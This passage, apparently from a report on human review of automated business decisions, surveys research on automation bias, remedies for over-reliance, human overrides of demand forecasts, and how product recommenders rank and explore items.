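Suppose a loan officer judges 85% of applications correctly and a scoring system judges 95% correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, 10,000 applications would divide as follows.

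| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 8,075 | 425 |
| Officer wrong | 1,425 | 75 |

An officer who always follows the system gets 9,500 applications right instead of 8,500. In 425 cases she gives up a correct judgement for a wrong one, and a researcher counting negative consultations would record every one. She would get the worst possible score in an experiment that measured only her response to wrong advice. But following the system also corrects 1,425 of her own mistakes, so overall she gets 1,000 more applications right.

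She also should not overrule the system whenever she disagrees with it. They disagree on 1,850 applications, and the system is right about 1,425 of them, or 77%. To do better than always following the system, she needs a way to tell when she is likely to be right and the system wrong.

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to an automated system can be rational, particularly when the system reliably does much better than people at a task people can't check in a reasonable time. They distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, which they compare to negligence, a person follows the system without looking at accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person has seen the contrary evidence and may even have reached the right answer, but treats the system as the higher authority. They classify the 38 pathology cases as strong.

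Jovchevski and colleagues define overtrust as relying on a system more than its abilities warrant, however confident the person feels. This is their answer to the possible objection that those pathologists were sensibly unsure of themselves. The definition is correct, but they go on to judge trust by whether the resulting decisions were right. By that test, the loan officer's 425 errors would look like overtrust even though following the system was her best policy. The 38 cases are harder to excuse, since the AI misled the experts more often than it corrected them at the 25% line, and the screen showed which cells the AI had detected. But each pathologist saw only 20 images and had little chance to learn how reliable the AI was.

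Their other answer is more convincing. They describe a loan officer who thinks a small-business applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, though she isn't confident. The system rates the applicant as high-risk. She has a specific reason to doubt the rating, because she knows the system's data include too few gig workers, but she defers because it has usually been accurate. If the system were right about only 60% of such applicants while she remained right about 85%, she would be right in 79% of their disagreements. Deferring to it because of its overall record would then be a mistake, even if this applicant later defaulted.

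Jovchevski and colleagues also object to strong automation bias on moral grounds, arguing that it interferes with people's ability to act on their own judgement and with their duty to use that judgement when the stakes are high. An applicant who asks for a person to reconsider a refusal has good reason to object if the reviewer simply defers to the system. The moral objection has little force for low-stakes decisions, such as which jacket to display.

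Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, draws the opposite conclusion from human weakness. He argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow AI advice least when it would help them most. He recommends that decision-makers who recognise this limitation commit in advance to deferring to the AI. Such a commitment would give the loan officer her extra 1,000 correct decisions, but it would also prevent her from using what she knows about gig workers, unless she had made an exception for them beforehand.

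*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should weigh an AI system's output alongside other reasons instead of letting it replace them. In principle this is the best policy because it uses all the information, but it requires people to weigh the reasons well, which Agarwal's radiologists did not.

The word "over-reliance" can mislead. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that it encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes. A person may follow wrong advice because she never looked at the other evidence, discounted it, or looked at it without taking it in. An experiment that records only the final answer doesn't show which of these happened. Jovchevski and colleagues would also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload from automation bias, so a merchandiser who has to approve 4,000 jackets before lunch might not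 count as biased. Her employer should be concerned either way, because the wrong jackets still get approved.

### What applies to commercial decisions

These experiments are good evidence that wrong advice can sway competent people even when they have the means to reject it. Pilots, doctors, pathologists and teachers have all been swayed, so merchandisers and loan officers probably can be too. The size of the effect is much harder to generalize, since it depends on the task, on how well people perform without the machine, and on which denominator the researchers use.

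The percentages also do not directly give the share of errors that a reviewer catches, which the cost-of-review calculation requires. The cadets switched to wrong advice in about 8% of the trials where they received it, but they would not have caught all of the other 92%, because sometimes they had given the same wrong answer before seeing the advice. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, they would have caught roughly 69% of the AI's errors. For the public, the same calculation gives about 34%.

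Even those figures may be too high for an office where the software's proposal appears first, because the cadets had to answer before they saw any advice. Errors are also rarer in commercial systems than in most experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people accepted wrong advice more often when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer at a store whose software is right 99% of the time might therefore miss a larger share of its errors than the physicians did, though there would be far fewer of them.

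Some differences could instead make a merchandiser less likely than the participants in these experiments to accept wrong advice. She sees sales and returns, so she can learn where the software tends to go wrong, while participants in most of the experiments saw each case once. She may also know her products better than the members of the public who took part knew aircraft.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe a game with money at stake that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024. Participants looked at another player's record and decided whether to trust that player. Among those who thought the other player very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did so when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. The AI label had a much larger effect here than Goulas and colleagues found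 among teachers. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a commercial decision, but a game between strangers is still very different from approving a supplier or an advertising budget.

None of these experiments tested merchandisers, advertising buyers or demand planners. Goulas and colleagues list finance and hiring among the fields where researchers could still try their method. There is also little recent evidence on omission errors, which matter most when people monitor an automated system. Kahn's experiment could not measure them, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. To measure omissions in a shop, researchers would have to let some faults pass without an alert and record how long employees took to notice them.

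## What makes people check automated advice

Human approval is more useful if reviewers can learn to catch more of a system's errors. Researchers have tried to help them by paying for accuracy, making errors easier to correct, flagging doubtful cases, explaining the advice, and making people think before they see it. Some of these methods reduce over-reliance but also lead people to reject more good advice, which can leave a firm worse off if its software is usually right.

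### Paying people to be right

Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the automation bias in experiments arises because participants gain nothing by being careful. If so, paying participants for accuracy should remove most of it.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people for *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model, and the researchers chose questions that it almost always got wrong. In one early experiment without rewards, access to the AI cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3%. In the later experiments, participants who earned nothing for accuracy got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2%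 with it, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would have got right. Their average confidence, measured in one experiment, was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

At work, people often pass a doubtful case to someone with the time to investigate it by saying "I don't know", so a reviewer who stops admitting doubt will refer fewer cases.

The researchers then paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing. The table shows the results of the last experiment, in which the advice appeared automatically, as it often does in workplace software.

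| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no reward | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| No AI, reward | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI, no reward | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| AI, reward | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Rewards doubled the accuracy of people who saw the advice, but these people were still right only about half as often as those who didn't see it. At these rates, a person who saw the advice would lose about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about four cents for a person who didn't. In an earlier experiment where participants had to request the advice, rewards reduced the number of questions on which they asked for it from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six.

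Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the AI was nearly always wrong, but the participants had little way of knowing that. When the researchers tried three leading models on the same questions, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right, so someone used to such models could reasonably have expected good answers. A reviewer who knows her system's record might behave differently. The researchers also note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the AI is usually right.

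Bigger rewards may make people check automated advice more carefully. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), 114 people solved large mazes with an AI's help. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when each correct solution earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

### The work of correcting a mistake

People may also let an error through because fixing it takes extra work. To test this, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables with a proposed figure for each. Half the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which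 came with a wrong figure.

Workers who had to supply the correct figure rejected fewer proposals. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the researchers found no effect on accuracy after adjusting for age, sex and other characteristics.

Whether firms should make corrections effortless depends on how often their software is wrong. In this experiment, more than half of the scored figures were wrong. If a firm's software is usually right, however, making corrections slightly harder could prevent more needless changes than useful ones. The firm would still want to make them effortless if a missed error could be disastrous. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the proposals and another correct the rejected ones, so that nobody creates extra work for herself by finding a mistake.

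Half the workers also had a chance at a 75-pence bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but this made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely, but it also couldn't help much with errors that workers didn't know how to recognize. Workers caught 82% of slips such as confused digits, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules.

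Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. Workers who had expressed more scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. But they also rejected more correct figures, so a firm with very accurate software should hesitate to choose reviewers for their scepticism.

### Warnings about particular cases

Reviewers could use their time better if they knew which cases deserved suspicion. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice for three cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, along with a percentage rating and a traffic light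 for each recommendation.

The physicians with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Faulty advice lowered scores by 14 points in the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, so the warnings may recover a good part of the loss, although the two trials used different models and compared different groups. Because the physicians received both kinds of warning together, the trial doesn't show whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic light helped.

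According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the color of the light depended on how three models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings were 100%.

This method should work best on errors that the models can detect, and the deliberate errors in the trial may have been unusually easy to detect. Models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, so all three might approve the same wrong diagnosis.

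Reviewers would probably not notice that such a signal was wrong. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of the participants who worked with an overconfident AI realised its stated confidence was too high. The overconfident AI's users had an over-reliance rate of 41%, compared with 28% among people who saw calibrated confidence. A firm that adds warnings therefore has to keep checking them against results.

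If the signal is reliable, the firm can also use it for selective automation and show people only the doubtful cases. The physicians in the trial had to work through all six cases, whatever colour the light was.

### When explanations help

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants, concluded that explaining a system's advice often makes the system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Many designers had hoped explanations would help people spot more errors, but both very technical and very simple ones can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. The review found better support for getting people to verify the advice themselves.

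Vasconcelos and colleagues explain why so many explanations fail to reduce over-reliance. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, people have little reason to check it. They can do the task themselves or, more easily, just accept the answer. Explanations should therefore reduce over-reliance only when checking them is much easier than solving the problem.

Five studies tested this idea with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it highlighted its route, which passed through a wall whenever its answer was wrong. The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones, where finding the route alone was hard. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help, because they were laborious to follow. In the version that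 made errors most obvious, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

A highlighted route through a maze is an unusually good explanation because it shows everything needed to check the answer. A loan officer who sees a credit score with the explanation "irregular income" still can't tell whether the applicant will repay. Some business decisions are easier to check. If the clothing store's software proposes a jacket and shows the matching recall entry beside it, the merchandiser can see the problem immediately. But software could also block the recalled jacket without her, as it could many other errors that are this easy to display.

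### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. The AI correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. Some participants had to click to see the AI's suggestion, some had to decide before seeing it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The researchers analysed the answers of 199 people.

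| Choosing the right ingredient to remove | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, forcing made people much better at resisting its advice, though they still did worse than people without AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five percentage points on the meals where the AI was right, which nearly cancelled out the gain on the others.

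The balance would be worse with more accurate software. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time instead of 25%, and people responded in the same way, forcing would lead them to fix about 10 more errors but reject about 48 more correct suggestions in every 1,000 decisions. Forcing would then make sense only if missing an error did about five times as much harm as rejecting good advice, as it might in medicine.

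Forcing may also annoy some users. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate explanations (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, although those differences could be due to chance. Reviewers annoyed by the extra step may look for a way around it. For example, a merchandiser with 4,000 jackets to approve could enter any first answer just to reach the next screen.

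Later tests suggest that the kind of thinking users are asked to do matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI's plan for a writing task before judging its draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Questions about what would happen if a step changed were less effective, yet users considered them more helpful, so user feedback may be a poor guide to which design works. Asking both kinds of question was no better than asking about assumptions alone.

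Other attempts have failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a 373-person experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forms of forcing did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. This was clearest among participants who do not enjoy demanding thinking, who may need help most.

### Accountability and training

Employers can also hold reviewers responsible for their accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which accountability reduced over-reliance and commission errors. Consistent with this, Marcoccia and colleagues found that people use AI advice more selectively when they lose something by answering wrongly. Accountability should work only if reviewers have the time and information to do better.

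The evidence for training is weaker. The 20-hour course in the 2025 trial did not stop physicians from being misled. Participants in the 2026 trial all had at least ten hours of training, and the warnings still improved their scores. Letting people see the software fail may not be enough either. In Beck's experiment, workers who saw three wrong figures in a row at the start were no better at catching errors afterwards than workers who saw three correct ones.

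### What a firm can afford

One second of work by an employee earning $20 an hour costs a little over half a cent. The product recommendations in the earlier example cost shoppers an average of one cent each, so two seconds of checking would cost more than it could save. For decisions this small, a firm can afford automatic confidence signals that flag a few cases for a person to check, and audits of a small sample. If each audit costs 50 cents and the firm audits one decision in 500, auditing costs a tenth of a cent per decision.

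Rewards have a similar problem. The 50-cent payment that reduced over-reliance in the mazes is far too much for a decision worth a few cents. The prize in Beck's experiment cost less than a penny per table, which is closer to what such a firm could pay, but it had no useful effect. Training costs little per decision if a reviewer makes many of them. A 20-hour course costs $400 in wages, or 0.4 cents per decision over 100,000 decisions, but the reviewer still has to spend time on each one.

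Cognitive forcing suits decisions where errors are more expensive. A 30-second wait costs about 17 cents in wages, or $167 per 1,000 decisions. Suppose the wait has the effects estimated above for software that is wrong 5% of the time, and each needless rejection leads only to a second look costing $1. The firm would then pay about $215 per 1,000 decisions to fix ten more errors, so the wait would be worthwhile if an error cost more than about $22. If rejecting a good suggestion lost a sale instead, that threshold would be much higher.

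The lender from the earlier examples can afford nearly all of these remedies. Each of its errors costs $5,000, and its loan officers earn $40 an hour. An extra 30 seconds per application would cost 33 cents, so it would pay for itself if it prevented one more error in every 15,000 applications without causing new ones. The lender can also afford to test the remedies on its own staff to see which works, using applications whose errors it already knows.

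## Demand forecasting and whether human overrides improve it

A retailer can test its reviewers more easily than a lender can. Within weeks it knows how much of each product it sold, so it can check whether an employee's change brought the software's forecast closer to actual demand. The check is less reliable for products that sold out, because the retailer doesn't know how many more it could have sold. Researchers have compared forecasts this way for decades, and some have recently measured how the changes affect profit.

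### How a forecast becomes an order

Suppose the clothing store must order a season's supply of a rain jacket at once. It buys each jacket for $40, sells it for $100 and marks leftovers down to $25. It misses $60 of profit for each jacket it is short and loses $15 for each one left over.

Because these costs differ, the software needs more than a single best guess. It forecasts a range of demand:

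| Jackets | 62 | 80 | 100 | 125 | 138 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that demand will be no higher | 10% | 25% | 50% | 80% | 90% |

It then calculates the critical ratio, a standard formula in inventory management:

critical ratio = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + overstock cost) = $60 ÷ ($60 + $15) = 0.8.

The best order is 125 jackets, which has an 80% chance of covering demand. The 125th jacket has a 20% chance of selling, which earns an average of 0.2 × $60 = $12, and an 80% chance of being left over, which costs an average of 0.8 × $15 = $12. Any further jacket would lose money on average. If demand follows a bell curve, ordering 125 costs the store an average of about $630 in missed sales and leftovers, while ordering 100, the middle of the range, costs about $900.

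The software can then subtract jackets already in stock or on their way and send the order to the supplier without anyone approving it. For products that the store restocks every week, the software repeats the calculation for the period until the next delivery. Unsold items can still sell the following week, so overstocking costs less and the ratio is higher.

Sometimes the best order is smaller than expected sales. A supermarket that pays $3 for a salad, sells it for $4 and throws away leftovers has a critical ratio of $1 ÷ ($1 + $3) = 0.25. With the same range of demand, it should order 80 salads, although it expects to sell about 100. An employee who doesn't know the reason might think this is a mistake and raise the order.

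The result depends on how accurate the inputs are. If demand for the jacket were two-thirds more spread out than the forecast implies, the best order would be 142. The shortage cost is also partly a guess, because a shopper who can't get one jacket may buy another or go to a competitor.

### What planners' changes do to accuracy

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where demand planners could change the software's figures. On average, the changes improved accuracy at three of the four. Large changes tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Lowering a forecast was also much more likely to improve it than raising it.

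*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the research, gives separate figures for the three manufacturers and the retailer. The errors are percentages of actual sales.

| | Software's average error | Average error after the change | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34.4% |
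| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 20.5% |

These averages somewhat exaggerate the harm from raising forecasts, because a forecast that is too high can be wrong by several hundred percent, while one that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100%. By the median, which is less sensitive to such extremes, the manufacturers' increases slightly improved accuracy, but the retailer's still doubled the error, from 21.2% to 43.2%. The retailer's smaller increases went in the right direction only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance.

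Optimism is one likely reason for the increases. Office politics may be another, since 92% of the forecasters in an earlier study of one multinational thought that politics influenced their forecasts. Planners may also raise a forecast to avoid running out, which makes sense only if the ordering software doesn't already allow for shortages. In the jacket example, the order based on the critical ratio already includes 25 jackets above the middle forecast to guard against shortages. If a planner also raises the forecast by 25 to be safe, the store orders 150, and its average cost rises from about $630 to about $795.

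The planners' successes are also less impressive because the software was weak. It mostly extrapolated from past sales and used no information about promotions. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than either the software's forecasts or the planners'. Some of the helpful changes may therefore have corrected faults that a better system would not have had.

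*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, and raising a forecast was again more likely to do harm than lowering one. The researchers found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Planners seemed to react to irrelevant cues instead. The researchers got better forecasts by correcting the planners' changes for bias. For instance, if a firm's planners usually raise forecasts by twice as much as they should, its software could halve every increase.

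### What overrides do to profit

A more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily earn more money, since an error on a jacket with a $60 profit matters more than one on a salad. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured profit directly at an American retailer of car parts. The retailer's software recommended removing products that were selling too poorly to deserve shelf space. The company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random.

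The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, though they raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The software had little sales history for these products, but the buyers could ask suppliers about them. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealership, so manufacturers learn which parts are failing before an independent retailer sells any. The overall result was negative because most of the products were older.

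Every override in this experiment kept a product, which is more like raising a forecast than lowering one. Merchants were also deciding which products to stock, not how many to order. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes an experiment closer to the ordering problem, at a spare-parts chain. Merchants there could change the demand forecast that an algorithm used to manage inventory. Their changes raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation, a better result than most human–AI combinations achieve.

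The web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues shows that 97% of the gain from the merchants' changes came from the fifth of the 17,476 products that had earned the most the year before. The changes reduced profit on some of the low earners. If a merchant needs two minutes per product, reviewing everything takes 583 hours, while reviewing only the top fifth takes 117 and keeps nearly all of the gain. New products, which were only 3% of the total, stood out again. The merchants cut the average squared error of forecasts for new products by about 60% but made almost no difference to forecasts for established ones.

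The two experiments may disagree because merchants in the 2025 experiment supplied information and left the final calculation to the algorithm, while buyers in the earlier one overruled the algorithm. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* offers some support for this. In a laboratory experiment combined with a field study, forecasts were more accurate when an algorithm learned how much weight to give people's judgement than when people adjusted its output afterwards. But the two car-parts experiments also involved different decisions and products, so they can't show that the way people contributed caused the opposite results.

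People who can override ordering software can also change when an order goes out. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes store managers who repeatedly postponed orders that the software recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. When an order is late, the store can use up the extra stock it held, based on the critical ratio, for an unusually busy week.

### Information and noise

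A merchant who knows something useful can still make a forecast worse by adjusting it too far. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 and actual sales are 120. A merchant who hears that demand is growing and adds 30 reduces the error from 20 to 10, but adding 50 would increase it to 30. An adjustment in the right direction makes the forecast less accurate when it is more than twice the software's error.

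The appendix to the 2025 experiment extends this to many forecasts. Let ε be the software's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let η be the merchant's change. After the change, the variance of the error is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2 × cov(ε, η).

The middle term is the noise that the merchants' changes add, and it is always positive if the changes differ at all. The covariance is negative when merchants tend to raise forecasts that are too low and lower those that are too high. Their changes therefore reduce the variance only if

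cov(ε, η) < −½ × var(η).

In the experiment, the changes added 2,361 to the variance, but the last term removed 4,130, for a net reduction of about 1,770.

Small changes to a forecast add little noise, so they need only a little information behind them to be worthwhile. In the 2009 study, small changes often made forecasts worse, which suggests that planners had almost no information behind them. The 2006 paper suggests this is because planners make large changes when they trust their information and small ones to hedge when they don't. It also cites experiments in which people saw patterns in random variation. In one, they kept changing forecasts even though a display showed that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

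*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts for 1,888 products that a multinational supplier sold through a large Chinese online retailer. People helped most with long-range forecasts when uncertainty was low, and least with short-range forecasts when it was high. Erratic short-term sales give people the most false patterns to react to, even though uncertainty is often why managers want a person involved. The researchers compared similar products rather than assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

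### Why people reject a better forecast

Planners may also override good forecasts because they have lost confidence in the software. In three of the five studies on algorithm aversion by Dietvorst and colleagues, the task was to predict MBA students' performance from their application data. A statistical model used the same data. Participants first saw the results of the model's forecasts, a person's forecasts, both or neither, depending on their group. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or the person's would determine their bonus. In most of the studies, that person was the participant.

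The model was more accurate than people throughout. People's errors were 15–29% larger in the student task and 90–97% larger when ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

Participants were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own. Although this compares separate experiments, it suggests that employees may be most averse to forecasting software when it would replace their own forecasts. Participants who chose themselves made a mistake, because they had no information that the model lacked, but a planner may have such information and therefore a good reason to reject a forecast.

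People are more willing to use a model's forecasts if they can adjust them slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test and told them that a model's forecasts were wrong by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a larger online experiment, the share rose from 47% to 71% when participants could make adjustments of up to 10 percentiles, and to 68% when they were limited to two. Participants who could make changes also forecast more accurately on average, because more of them stayed close to the model.

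A retailer whose planners ignore its software could copy this by letting them adjust each forecast by a few percent. The adjustments might make the forecasts worse, but the limit would keep the damage small. But it would also prevent useful large changes, such as halving the forecast for a shop that is about to close for two weeks. A better rule would allow larger changes if the planner records a specific reason.

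### How good automated forecasts are now

Planners' overrides now have to improve on forecasts from much better software. In the M5 competition of 2020, entrants forecast Walmart's sales of 3,049 products in ten stores, and the leading entries used LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees. A retailer has to train such a model on its own sales records.

Newer pretrained models learn general patterns from a large dataset and can then forecast a retailer's sales without further training. Their designs are based heavily on language models. For the original version of Chronos, Amazon converted numbers into tokens, the units of text that language models process, and trained a language model to predict them.

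In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) tested the successor to Chronos on 100 forecasting tasks from retail, energy, healthcare and other fields. They scored each model by how much it improved on a forecast that repeats the previous season's values. Chronos-2 scored 11.8 percentage points higher than the best model trained for the particular task and 5.2 points higher than the next-best pretrained model. It can forecast sales of 100 products in less than a second on a mid-range graphics chip. It also accepts planned promotions as an input and forecasts a range of outcomes, so a retailer can apply the critical ratio directly.

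A model that does best on average across many fields may not be the best for a particular shop. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, compared several kinds of model, including pretrained ones, on nine data sets from four retailers. For products with a sales history, they recommend averaging the forecasts of LightGBM and a "world model", both tuned on the retailer's own data. The world model keeps a running summary of each product's situation and updates it according to planned prices and promotions. The average had the lowest error in 22 of 27 comparisons.

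For existing products that the researchers had left out of training, the world model did much better alone. Its forecasts were within 11% of actual sales, while LightGBM's were sometimes as much as a third too low. The researchers did not test newly launched products with no sales yet. Those are the hardest for software to forecast, and they are similar to the products on which the car-parts buyers did best.

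These improvements make some overrides obsolete. When software only extrapolated from past sales, a planner who knew about next week's promotion had good reason to raise the forecast. If the software now has the promotion calendar, raising the forecast for that promotion counts it twice.

### Which overrides are worth keeping

A person's knowledge is most likely to help when it is specific, reliable and missing from the data. If a shop will close for two of the next four weeks and the software has no record of the closure, a manager who halves the forecast will almost certainly improve it. The same goes for a promotion that nobody has entered in the calendar, or a supplier's report that dealers are ordering a new part in large numbers. A general feeling that sales will pick up is a much weaker reason to change the forecast, especially for an established product with years of sales records.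 Sudden shocks such as the pandemic are harder, because the software has no data on similar events and the planner has no experience of them.

Where possible, the manager should enter the closure or promotion as data and let the software recalculate the order. The next forecast will then account for it too, and the software won't treat two weeks without sales as a collapse in demand.

Retailers can also test whether their own planners' overrides help. A chain could ignore a random tenth of the overrides for a few months and compare profits on those products with profits on the products where it applied them, separately for new and established products and for high and low earners. If the overrides lose money on low-earning, established products, the chain can automate those orders and give the planners more time to talk to suppliers about new products.

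## Product recommendation and the harm it can do

Nobody could review an online shop's recommendations one by one, as a merchant can with the forecasts for its best-earning products. The shop has only a fraction of a second to make new recommendations each time a shopper opens a page. In *Can AI decision-making emulate human reasoning?*, an article for IBM, Zax gives Amazon's product suggestions as an example of a low-stakes decision that AI already makes routinely. That description fits most suggestions, but it fits less well when the product is dangerous or when the software also buys it.

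### How a recommender decides

When a shopper opens the clothing store's home page, the software first picks perhaps a few hundred candidates from 50,000 products. It uses a quick method, such as finding items that often sell to people with similar past purchases. A slower, more accurate model then predicts how likely she is to click on or buy each one. The software ranks them, shows the top few and records her response, which becomes training data for later predictions.

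Matrix factorisation, a common way to make the predictions, gives each shopper and each product a short list of numbers. To score a match, the software multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the results. If a shopper's numbers are 0.9 and 0.2 and a hiking jacket's are 0.8 and 0.1, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. An evening coat with 0.1 and 0.9 would score only 0.27. The software learns the numbers by fitting them to past purchases, so nobody has to label the first one "outdoors".

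A recommender that always showed the products with the best predictions would learn nothing about the rest. Exploration means showing some uncertain items to find out how well they sell. Suppose 3% of shoppers who see a store's leading jacket buy it. A new jacket has an 80% chance of selling to 1% of the shoppers who see it and a 20% chance of selling to 6%. Its average is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%, below the leading jacket's 3%, so a ranking based on averages would never show it.

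Showing the new jacket to 1,000 shoppers instead of the leader loses the store an average of ten sales. If about 60 of them buy it, the new jacket is better and will bring 3,000 extra sales over the next 100,000 shoppers. This happens one time in five, so the average gain is 600 sales, far more than the ten lost in the test.

People still choose what the software should maximize. Suppose the leading jacket earns the store $60 per sale and 3% of shoppers buy it, while another earns $80 but only 2.5% buy it. The first jacket ranks higher by purchases, but the second ranks higher by profit because it earns $2.00 per shopper, compared with $1.80 for the first. People also decide which products the software must never show and how to test a new version before every shopper gets it.

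### Why a poor suggestion usually does little harm

A shopper who dislikes a suggestion can scroll past it. Clicks arrive within seconds and many purchases within days, so the software can correct a poor prediction quickly. The store can also test two versions of the ranking on randomly chosen groups. To reliably detect a rise from 3% to 3.3% in the share of shoppers who buy, it would need about 53,000 shoppers in each group. A large store might get enough shoppers in a day, while one with 500 visitors a day would need about seven months.

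Personalised suggestions also help people find things they want. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much viewing would fall if Netflix used simpler methods. It would fall by 4% with matrix factorisation, which Netflix relied on about a decade ago, by 12% if everyone saw the most popular titles, and by 16% if the suggestions were random. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix, and the figures come from a statistical model, although its predictions agreed fairly well with a separate experiment. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised recommendations increased consumption at Wayfair, a furniture retailer.

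Customers can view or buy more without benefiting, and Zielnicki and colleagues avoid precise claims about how much viewers gain. Still, shopping would probably be worse for most people if a shop stopped recommending products or had a merchandiser pick the same ones for everyone.

### Popular products and sellers nobody sees

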